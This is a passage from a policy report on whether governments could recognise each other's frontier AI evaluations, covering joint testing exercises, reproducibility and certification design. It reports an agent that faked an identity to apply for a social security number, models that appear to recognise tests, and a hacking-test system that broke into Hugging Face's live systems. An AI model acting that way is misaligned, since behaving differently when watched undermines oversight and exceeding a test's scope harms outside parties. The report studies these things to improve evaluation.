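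Developers also kept some freedom. They agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets a government institute test its models may not have to change anything. They committed more clearly to having ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training.

Small differences in wording suggest that the text was still being revised that day. The French and Dutch versions list verification, transparency, incident reporting and risk management among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves out verification.

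Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, but governments would struggle to apply a shared limit until their tests give comparable results.

### American testing and the classified benchmark

Any recognition agreement would have to connect national systems that work very differently. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

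On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump added a second route with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

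The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and one of the unknowns was whether it prevents models from being shared with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

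The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the system voluntary "in name only". The administration could already restrict who used a company's models. Ten days after it signed the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including cyber defenders in partner countries, from using two of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, and the department lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it.

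A foreign institute testing either model would presumably have lost access too. Even a well-designed recognition agreement would be fragile if one government could stop the others from checking its results.

### What a classified criterion does to recognition

Australian officials who receive a Dutch firewall certificate can read the criteria, the vendor's claims and the public certification report. A government that wanted to rely on the American decision about a frontier model would probably learn, at most, whether the model was covered.

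That answer may not be very informative. Suppose the secret benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 60. The American label would then be "not covered" for both a model that scores 58 and a model that scores 5. A country whose hospitals use old and poorly defended computers might want to be warned about any model that scores above 40, but it couldn't tell from the label that only the first model did.

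Secrecy also prevents foreign testers from repeating the evaluation, and foreign experts can't watch American officials apply the threshold without US clearance. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't mention other governments. If the United States did share the benchmark with close allies, they could rely on the results privately but couldn't explain to the public or to a developer why they had accepted them.

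The CCRA's exception for classified uses is narrower, because it depends on what the product will protect. The American benchmark's criterion is classified even when the model is a commercial product that will handle no secrets. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a government worried about biological weapons or loss of control would need other evidence anyway.

Keeping part of a test secret makes sense because published hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the answers. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, nevertheless wants a public set of evaluations alongside the classified one. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) points out that the algorithms protecting federal computers are public and that the government has validated encryption products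 under FIPS 140 since 1995. Taylor now runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, so he might benefit from such a scheme.

His comparison works better for methods than for test questions. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but a question loses most of its value once a model has trained on the answer. The Network's guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason. A government could still publish the kinds of tasks it uses and its threshold, which would give foreign governments much of what they need.

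### European, British and Chinese testing

The EU puts legal duties on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, try to make it misbehave, reduce any risks found and report serious incidents. Because the threshold is public, anyone who knows how much computation the training took can check whether a model exceeds it. The American benchmark measures something quite different, so a model could easily count under one system but not the other.

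A voluntary code of practice lets developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network's guidance, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a score should reflect the model's ability and not a fault in the test, it should hold under real conditions, and others should be able to reproduce it. A foreign institute could aim for the same qualities, but the Act does not oblige the European Commission to accept its findings. The Act does allow bodies in other countries to officially assess "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if the EU has an agreement with their government, but it has no matching provision for general-purpose models.

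Britain has an experienced testing institute but no dedicated AI law, so the institute depends on developers for access. The government intends to seek international agreement before it legislates, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Voluntary access lets the institute work quickly and closely with companies. But a company that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating, and foreign governments that relied on British tests would then get no new results.

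China runs a separate system. Since 2023, companies have had to assess the security of many public generative AI services and register them with the authorities. The services must also uphold "core socialist values". The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes similar controls in the United States, argues that registration has turned into licensing and lets the government veto AI products.

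A Chinese approval is therefore partly a judgement about political content, so few democracies would want to recognise it. A Chinese test of whether a model can help attack a power station would be much more useful abroad, provided foreign experts could examine the testers' methods. An agreement would have to separate security tests of this kind from judgements about political content.

### The Manchester Compact and the US-China divide

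On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He proposed four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

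Burnham did not say who would choose the independent experts or whether one country would have to accept another country's experts. Some of this may become clearer before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, by which time the British institute is due to publish details of new international standards. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That could spread a single method of testing faster than negotiations would, although countries that relied on British testers would also miss the problems those testers overlook.

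Unlike the Network and the Paris signatories, the G20 includes both China and the United States, which is a large advantage. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both countries on board. This will be hard. The two were moving further apart over AI diplomacy in mid-2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). China had proposed its own global AI cooperation organisation in 2025, to be headquartered in Shanghai.

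Chinese and Western experts still want some of the same things. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". This is close to what the Paris signatories promised. Two of the report's contributors, Nicolas Miailhe and Henry Papadatos, also signed the Paris Declaration for their organisations. The report does not commit any government, but it suggests that Chinese and Western experts could agree on a fair amount about evaluation methods.

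The same report used public information to assess 24 countries. Most were better at setting up institutions than at evaluation or verification. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Many governments would have little to contribute to a recognition agreement at first, though they could rely on other countries' results, as half the CCRA's members do.

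The newest pledges come from companies, which can't commit governments to trust each other's tests. In September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a White House meeting, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. Google signed even though it had stayed out of the Paris Declaration.

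### Commitments compared

The last row gives the CCRA's terms for comparison.

| Text | Share methods | Share results | Test jointly | Accept results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's agreed practices and guidance | Yes, for automated tests | Evaluators should report them, but members disagree on how much detail | No commitment | No |
| UK-Canada partnership | Yes, through regular exchanges | Information on risks and capabilities, some of it through intelligence channels | Governments will explore it | No |
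| Paris Declaration | Yes, through a common framework and repository | Yes, for non-sensitive findings in a standard format | No commitment | No |
| Manchester Compact (proposal) | Britain will publish standards for discussion | Developers should disclose risks and incidents | No commitment | No |
| CCRA | Yes, through a common standard | Yes, in public certification reports | No commitment | Yes, up to a set depth |

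## Experiments on whether evaluators reach the same result on the same AI model

In late 2024, three government institutes gave the same AI model the same school maths test, and their first scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The gap shrank to 1.6 points after they shared their code and read the model's answers together. Mutual recognition is based on the assumption that a second competent evaluator would reach much the same finding. This pilot is the clearest check on that assumption, because in the Network's later joint exercises members mostly divided the work instead of repeating it.

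### The 2024 pilot

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports tests that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta had released for anyone to download. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers. Both tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes wanted to study the testing procedure.

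| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. The institutes traced the gap between their scores to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long a response it allowed. For example, a program that cuts the model off mid-calculation marks a correct solution as wrong. Singapore's first score put the model's error rate at 10.1%, 2.7 times the corrected rate of 3.8%.

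If Singapore had worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt a plausible score like 89.9%. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same kind of error would make a model look safer than it is.

The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American institute let it reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions and asked for an immediate answer. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British score of 73.3 ± 0.4. That margin covers chance variation but not the choice of prompt, so a foreign official who saw only the British result would have badly underestimated the model. The institutes found it more informative to report the spread of scores across different prompts.

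### Ten languages and an AI judge

The Network's next exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards work outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea supplied native speakers to check translations or grade the answers. Japan and Australia also ran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing setups, but the main results come from Singapore's runs.

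A third AI model also graded every answer. Its grades differed from the human graders' in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu cases, but in 5% or less of cases in four of the ten languages.

An AI judge can agree with people about most answers and still miss many of the bad ones. The Japanese team examined 400 answers from each of two models. For one model, people found 30 answers unacceptable, and the AI judge accepted 19 of them. It therefore missed 63% of the unacceptable answers, even though it disagreed with people about acceptability in under 5% of all cases. For the other model, it accepted 40 of the 81 answers that people found unacceptable. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so only its rejections were reliable. The human graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have biased their grades towards agreement.

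Human graders also disagreed with each other. Two answers about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection had similar content, but the French grader thought the detail was enough to act on and the English grader did not. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes that evaluators need to standardise their criteria before they start.

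The choice of language mattered more than most of these disagreements. In the Japanese team's tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An accurate British result from English prompts could therefore mislead the Japanese government about how the model behaves in Japanese.

### Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents

Members tested agents in the third exercise, and every member except the United States took part. The Network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

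Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two unnamed models, and the other institutes graded the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%. The two AI judges' ratings differed from human ratings in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

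Some of the tasks had no obvious right answer, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders marked doubtful cases as a pass or fail, while others marked them as impossible to assess, which changes the percentages. Canada's chapter gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's chapter gives 60%, perhaps because the two institutes treated such cases differently.

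Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a smaller follow-up test, by Singapore and South Korea, of whether agents leak data during everyday work. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) note that automated and human grades can differ simply because people disagree about a task and its context.

Hacking tests avoid much of this, because the agent has to find a hidden string of text and software can check whether it did. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two further models, called E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task with the same tools and limits, and each institute then varied different settings.

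Most of the changes made little difference to the scores. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and changing the prompt each produced almost no extra successes. But chance strongly affected results on individual tasks. For 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Two institutes that ran each task once could easily have got different lists of solved tasks.

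The institutes also found faults in the test itself. One task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found possible problems with the test computers in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Three institutes that run the same faulty test will tend to agree on a score that is too low, so their agreement doesn't prove that the score is right.

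People can also introduce mistakes when they summarise results. The detailed analysis shows that Model E did worse as evaluators raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F was hardly affected. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's online summary repeats the error. A foreign evaluator who relied on the summary would adjust the temperature of the wrong model.

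### Advice on comparing, eliciting and recording

The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 addresses several of these problems. It recommends consistent grading but allows evaluators to tailor prompts to each model. It also recommends that they check any AI judge against human grades on a representative sample. The Japanese results suggest that this sample needs many bad answers, since a judge can agree with people on nearly all the good answers and still miss most of the bad ones.

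Tailoring prompts can inflate scores, because an evaluator who tries forty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. The guidance therefore divides the questions into three separate sets: two to five for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20–30%, kept unseen, for the final score. NAAIMES describes failing to separate tuning from final testing as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

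This works well for large benchmarks but less well for small ones. With Cybench's 40 tasks, the final set would contain only 8 to 12. If it contained ten, a model that can solve half of all tasks of this kind would score 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, about a third of the time. Two careful institutes that drew different sets could easily get different results. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

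How evaluators count successes can affect the result even more than the sample does. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, an evaluator who reports the average success rate will report 20%. An evaluator who allows ten attempts and counts any success has an 89% chance of recording the task as solved (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but the higher one may be more relevant to a government worried about attackers who can keep trying.

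For these reasons, the guidance asks evaluators to keep full logs of what the model and any AI judge wrote. They should also record the model's version, the company that ran it, the version of the test code, the prompts and the scoring rules. They should label which runs were trials and which were final, and note the settings they tried and rejected. A foreign institute could then see whether a score came from one planned run or was the best of forty runs.

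Companies that run models on their own computers sometimes compress or misconfigure them, which can weaken the models without any obvious sign. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This would catch errors like Singapore's in the pilot. But if evaluators look for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's, their final results will tend to match the developer's.

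### A model that scored both 70.3% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the benchmark's standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both tests used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that it determines which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between requests.

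ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups for the previous model. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
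| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher on the adapted setup than on the standard one, but it beat the older GPT-6 Astra by fewer than eight points when both used the standard setup. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard one would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had made its model much worse. Extra spending doesn't explain the higher scores on the adapted setup, since GPT-6 Astra's run cost $19,000 on that setup and $26,000 on the standard one.

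Both figures are useful, but for different purposes. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is the fairer basis for comparing them. A government that wants to know what a customer could do with OpenAI's own interface needs the adapted figure. To make either one usable abroad, a certificate would have to record at least the following:

| Entry on the certificate | What a foreign government could learn from it |
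|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning effort | Whether the result applies to the model its citizens use |
| Harness and its version | What the model could remember and which tools it had |
| Set of tasks | Whether the developer could have trained the model on them |
| Attempts, limits and cost | How much effort the evaluator made |
| Company running the model, and active safeguards | Whether customers get the same service as the evaluator |
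| Scoring rule | What the percentage measures |
| Date of the test | Which later models and techniques the result leaves out |

The result would not be easy to check even with a complete certificate. ARC Prize used a "semi-private" set of tasks, so a foreign institute would need ARC Prize's cooperation to repeat the run. The adapted setup also preserves reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, so the institute would depend on OpenAI's interface.

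### Models that show signs of knowing about the test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave differently, and the result will be a weaker guide to its behavior in ordinary use. Seah and colleagues noticed signs of this in at least two of the larger model's English runs and five of the smaller one's, out of 156 tasks each. In one case, an agent invented an identity and applied for a US social security number while describing the task as a simulation.

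That agent may have gone further than it would in real use. Another model might behave better when it recognises a test. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, so evaluators can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to report when a model expresses awareness that it is being tested, but warns that a model may be aware without saying so. Measuring unspoken awareness is an open research question. Repeating the test abroad would not solve the problem, because a second institute using the same tasks would give the model the same clues and probably get the same misleading result.

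Product testers have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and reduced a car's emissions during them. Investigators could look for deliberate instructions in that software, but a model can learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to.

### Changes after the test

A firewall's owner can usually see from the version number that a patch has made the certificate out of date. But a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change the model, its memory or its tools without the customer doing anything. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, lists changes that might call for another test, including new tools such as web search, extra training for a particular field and the ability to handle longer documents. Outsiders can also find ways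 to get better results from a model that its developer hasn't changed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. An evaluator who had certified the lower score a week earlier would have followed the rules but missed most of what the model could do.

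Some changes matter less. When testers in the Network's agent exercise removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. A recognition agreement that required a full retest after every change would waste a lot of effort, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are minor. Common Criteria vendors also have to judge which changes are minor when they apply to maintain a certificate, but they decide when to change their product.

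### How quickly a result dates

CCRA certificates normally last five years, and an EAL 4 evaluation can take one or two years. OpenAI released two successors to GPT-5.6 Sol between the end of July and November 2026. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% two months later. UK AISI's most thorough tests could take several weeks, so a foreign government might receive the report on one model after its citizens had started using the next.

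If an institute shows that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that finding stays true of that model. A finding that the model failed may not last, because a better harness or prompt could let it succeed. Governments would probably rely on findings of failure when they let a model onto the market.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once a model scores 100%, the benchmark can't show how much better its successor is. The maths and reading tests in the 2024 pilot had probably reached that point before the institutes used them. When this happens, evaluators have to write harder tests, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

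### The AI tests closest to product certification

A Common Criteria laboratory examines a fixed version of a product against written requirements. The nearest AI equivalent is to test a downloadable model on questions whose answers software can check. Two institutes can confirm that their copies of the model are identical, then run the same code and compare every response. The maths test in the pilot met most of these conditions, and the institutes came close to agreement after correcting their software. The hacking tasks also come fairly close, if evaluators run each one several times and check that the test computers work.

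Evaluators are less likely to reach the same result when they test a model on its developer's servers, because they may not know exactly what is running. They are even less likely to agree on whether an agent behaved acceptably, because people disagree about what counts as acceptable, and AI judges disagree with people in about a quarter of cases. Both kinds of test are still important, because many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers and governments care a great deal about how agents behave.

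Product certification needs a written requirement that the product must meet, which even the most repeatable AI tests usually lack. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. It planned to set capability thresholds and to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. An institute with such a threshold for hacking could test a fixed version of a model against it, much as a laboratory tests a firewall, and a foreign institute with the same files could check the result.

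## Which design features would carry over to frontier AI evaluations

Governments could reuse most of the CCRA's design for frontier models, but they should leave out two parts: vendors who choose and pay their own evaluators, and results that stay valid for five years. They should also add a direct way to warn everyone who relies on a result when it turns out to be wrong, which certificate schemes have mostly lacked.

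In the table, "thin" evidence means that a feature sounds reasonable but nobody has compared results with and without it.

| Feature | Evidence from cybersecurity | Verdict for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods and report formats | Fair for comparing results, thin for security | Carries over if changed |
| Trial cases before admission | Thin | Carries over |
| Peer assessment | Thin | Carries over if compulsory and larger |
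| Cap on what members recognise | Thin | Carries over if changed |
| National security exception | Thin, but governments insist on it | Carries over if narrower |
| Public reports | Fair | Carries over |
| Vendor selects and pays the evaluator | Fair, and mostly against it | Does not carry over |
| Five-year expiry | Fair, and mostly against it | Does not carry over, but retesting triggers do |
| Incident channel tied to each result | Strong for faster repairs | Carries over |
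| Legal or purchasing consequences | Fair | Carries over if changed |

### Shared methods and report formats

A common standard lets an official in Canberra understand how a Dutch laboratory evaluated a firewall. Governments could hardly have recognised each other's certificates without one, though nobody has shown that the standard made products safer. Kash (2007), in *Faulty criteria*, complained that the Common Criteria focused on form over content and were too rigid to keep up with technology. A shared standard also doesn't stop members from diverging. Jon Rolf, a former director of the US scheme, told Daly (2026) that each nation's standards organisation had been pushing a cybersecurity agenda.

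Common methods help AI evaluators find mistakes. The institutes in the 2024 pilot closed most of the gap between their maths scores by sharing code. But it is too early to commit to one set of methods for long. NIST wrote in 2026 that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggests updating tests about once a quarter at first. By contrast, one Common Criteria profile took more than four years to get from outline to publication.

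Report formats are easier to agree on than test methods. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to transparency and proposes a card that records the context of each evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that every audit report set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in a standard structure. Governments could agree now on what evaluators must report and leave them more freedom in how they test, because institutes that all ran the same test would tend to miss the same things.

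### Trial cases before admission

The CCRA's shadow certification tries out new certification bodies on real cases. This is sensible and would be easier with AI, because members could give every applicant the same downloadable model, trained to hide some harmful abilities, and count how many each applicant found. Nobody has published figures on whether the bodies that passed shadow certification went on to do good work.

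Suppose the model has 20 hidden abilities and an institute must find at least 18 to pass. An institute that misses 10% of such abilities would pass about two-thirds of the time, whereas one that misses 30% would pass only about 4% of the time. A good institute that failed by chance could try again with another model. Applicants would still take more care than usual during the test, but a published pass mark would make it harder for one member to block an applicant for political reasons.

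### Peer assessment

Members also need to know whether an institute still works carefully after they admit it. The CCRA's assessments can't show this reliably because they are infrequent and voluntary, and may cover as few as two products.

AI institutes can keep complete logs of their tests, so assessors could check far more cases. If an institute mishandles one evaluation in ten, a random sample of 20 will include no mishandled evaluations 12% of the time, compared with 81% for a sample of two. Annual assessment seems about right, given how fast evaluation methods change. Assessment should also be compulsory, as it already is for the EU's more thorough product certificates, because a careless institute has the most reason to refuse.

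Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would oversee private AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The main obstacle is that logs contain company secrets and sometimes dangerous answers, so assessors may have to read them on the institute's premises. Some governments will not want foreign assessors there.

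### A cap on recognition

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) caps recognition by depth of evaluation, so members accept most certificates only up to Evaluation Assurance Level 2 (EAL 2). AI evaluations have no comparable scale, and capping recognition by type of finding would be more useful.

If an institute shows that a model can break into a network, a foreign government can confirm this from the log without having to trust the institute much. Accepting a report that the model failed takes more trust, because the testers may not have tried hard enough, may have used a poor setup or may have been fooled by a model that recognised the test. Members of an agreement could therefore accept any alarming finding from each other, but accept reassuring ones only from institutes that had passed a trial on that kind of test. They could leave judgements about whether an agent behaved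 acceptably out of the agreement until graders in different countries agree more often.

### The national security exception

Governments have always reserved the right to reject foreign certificates for products that protect secrets, and they would surely insist on a similar exception for AI. Unlike the certification of those products, an AI evaluation can itself produce a secret, such as a working method of attack. Nguyen (formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency), Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that examinations of American stockbrokers never had this problem.

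One proposal recommends three tiers of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what the model can do. It also warns that security designations tend to expand when nobody has defined them, so the exception for classified details should be narrow. A country may withhold details of an attack, but it should publish the kind of ability it tested and the threshold it used. Other countries should be free to reject any result whose basis they can't examine.

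### Public reports

Most of what outsiders know about certified products comes from public records, and the largest gaps come from nondisclosure agreements. Both facts favour publication.

Some parts of an AI report are too dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries or redacted versions and giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Secrecy about the rules themselves is harder to defend. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the American rules for reviewing frontier models were large ones, while open-source developers were largely left out.

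Leading AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others call for those evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms of work. Governments should also require each institute to publish yearly totals of the serious problems it found and how many the developers fixed. The CCRA never had this requirement. These figures would give future studies of evaluations usable data without revealing attack methods.

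### Who selects and pays the evaluator

Complaints, a few cases and a plausible mechanism suggest that vendors shop for lenient laboratories, though they don't show how often it happens. This evidence is enough reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators when alternatives exist.

The incentive to be lenient would probably be stronger in AI because there are so few frontier developers. A testing laboratory with 100 firewall vendors as customers risks little of its income by failing one, while an AI evaluator with five equally large customers would risk a fifth. Developers also control evaluators' access. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant it through individual contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

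The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would bar frontier companies from owning or governing evaluators, and evaluators from accepting any payment that depends on their findings. These rules are necessary but don't remove the conflict of interest, since an evaluator on a flat fee still wants the next contract. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the evaluators.

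Government institutes need access to the models but not the fees. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore put multiyear funding and model access in one agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

Mutual recognition will encourage multinational companies to shop for the easiest regulator if members accept each other's results before their standards are similar. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites preventing such shopping as one reason for countries to align their AI rules.

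### Expiry and retesting triggers

Five years was already a long time for a firewall certificate to remain valid, and Brundage and colleagues write that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when any of them fails. Automated systems would continuously monitor the fast-changing parts of a service, while auditors would periodically study slower-changing parts, such as a company's management.

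Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a company's processes and monitoring instead of a particular model at one point in time. This would reduce retesting, but a company with good processes can still release a dangerous model, and a foreign government wants to know about the model. A safer approach would combine a process review about once a year with results for each model that lapse after a few months or after any major change to it.

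### An incident channel tied to each result

This feature has the strongest evidence because it is the only one in the table with experimental support, which comes from randomised trials of warnings. Those trials measured repairs rather than break-ins, and AI incidents may not behave like unpatched servers.

Taylor describes a 2026 incident that shows the need to warn victims. During a test of hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models found a loophole and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in itself, five days before OpenAI realised that its test was the source. A victim with weaker defences would have needed a warning from OpenAI.

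Each published result could have its own number and a list of contacts in the governments and large organisations that rely on it. If someone discovers that the result is wrong, a single message would go directly to everyone on the list, without passing through a chain of national teams. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can often protect every customer with one repair. The contact list matters more for a downloadable model because, as in the Heartbleed case, there are thousands of copies that nobody can recall.

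### Legal or purchasing consequences

Purchasing rules got vendors to seek Orange Book evaluations, but mostly at the minimum grade.

Taylor calls federal purchasing the fastest tool available. He wants American agencies to pilot contracts that require suppliers to show which constraints were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares options for getting AI developers to protect their systems, drawing on seven American security regimes and expert interviews.

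| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ranking is based on the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, and it concerns the theft and misuse of models more than tests of what models can do. But it fits the Orange Book's history fairly well. Companies don't always resist legal duties. Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, said on Microsoft's podcast that around 2018 telecoms companies asked for a proper legal footing for their cooperation with the government. Their boards wanted to know whether competitors also had to pay for expensive security measures.

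Other proposals would use different methods. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has asked the US securities regulator to approve listing rules that would require an annual independent examination of a company's AI safeguards and an annual public report on them, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes letting a country import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its rules for frontier AI. That would be a powerful incentive, though Belfield admits that the case weakens if better algorithms reduce the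 need for chips.

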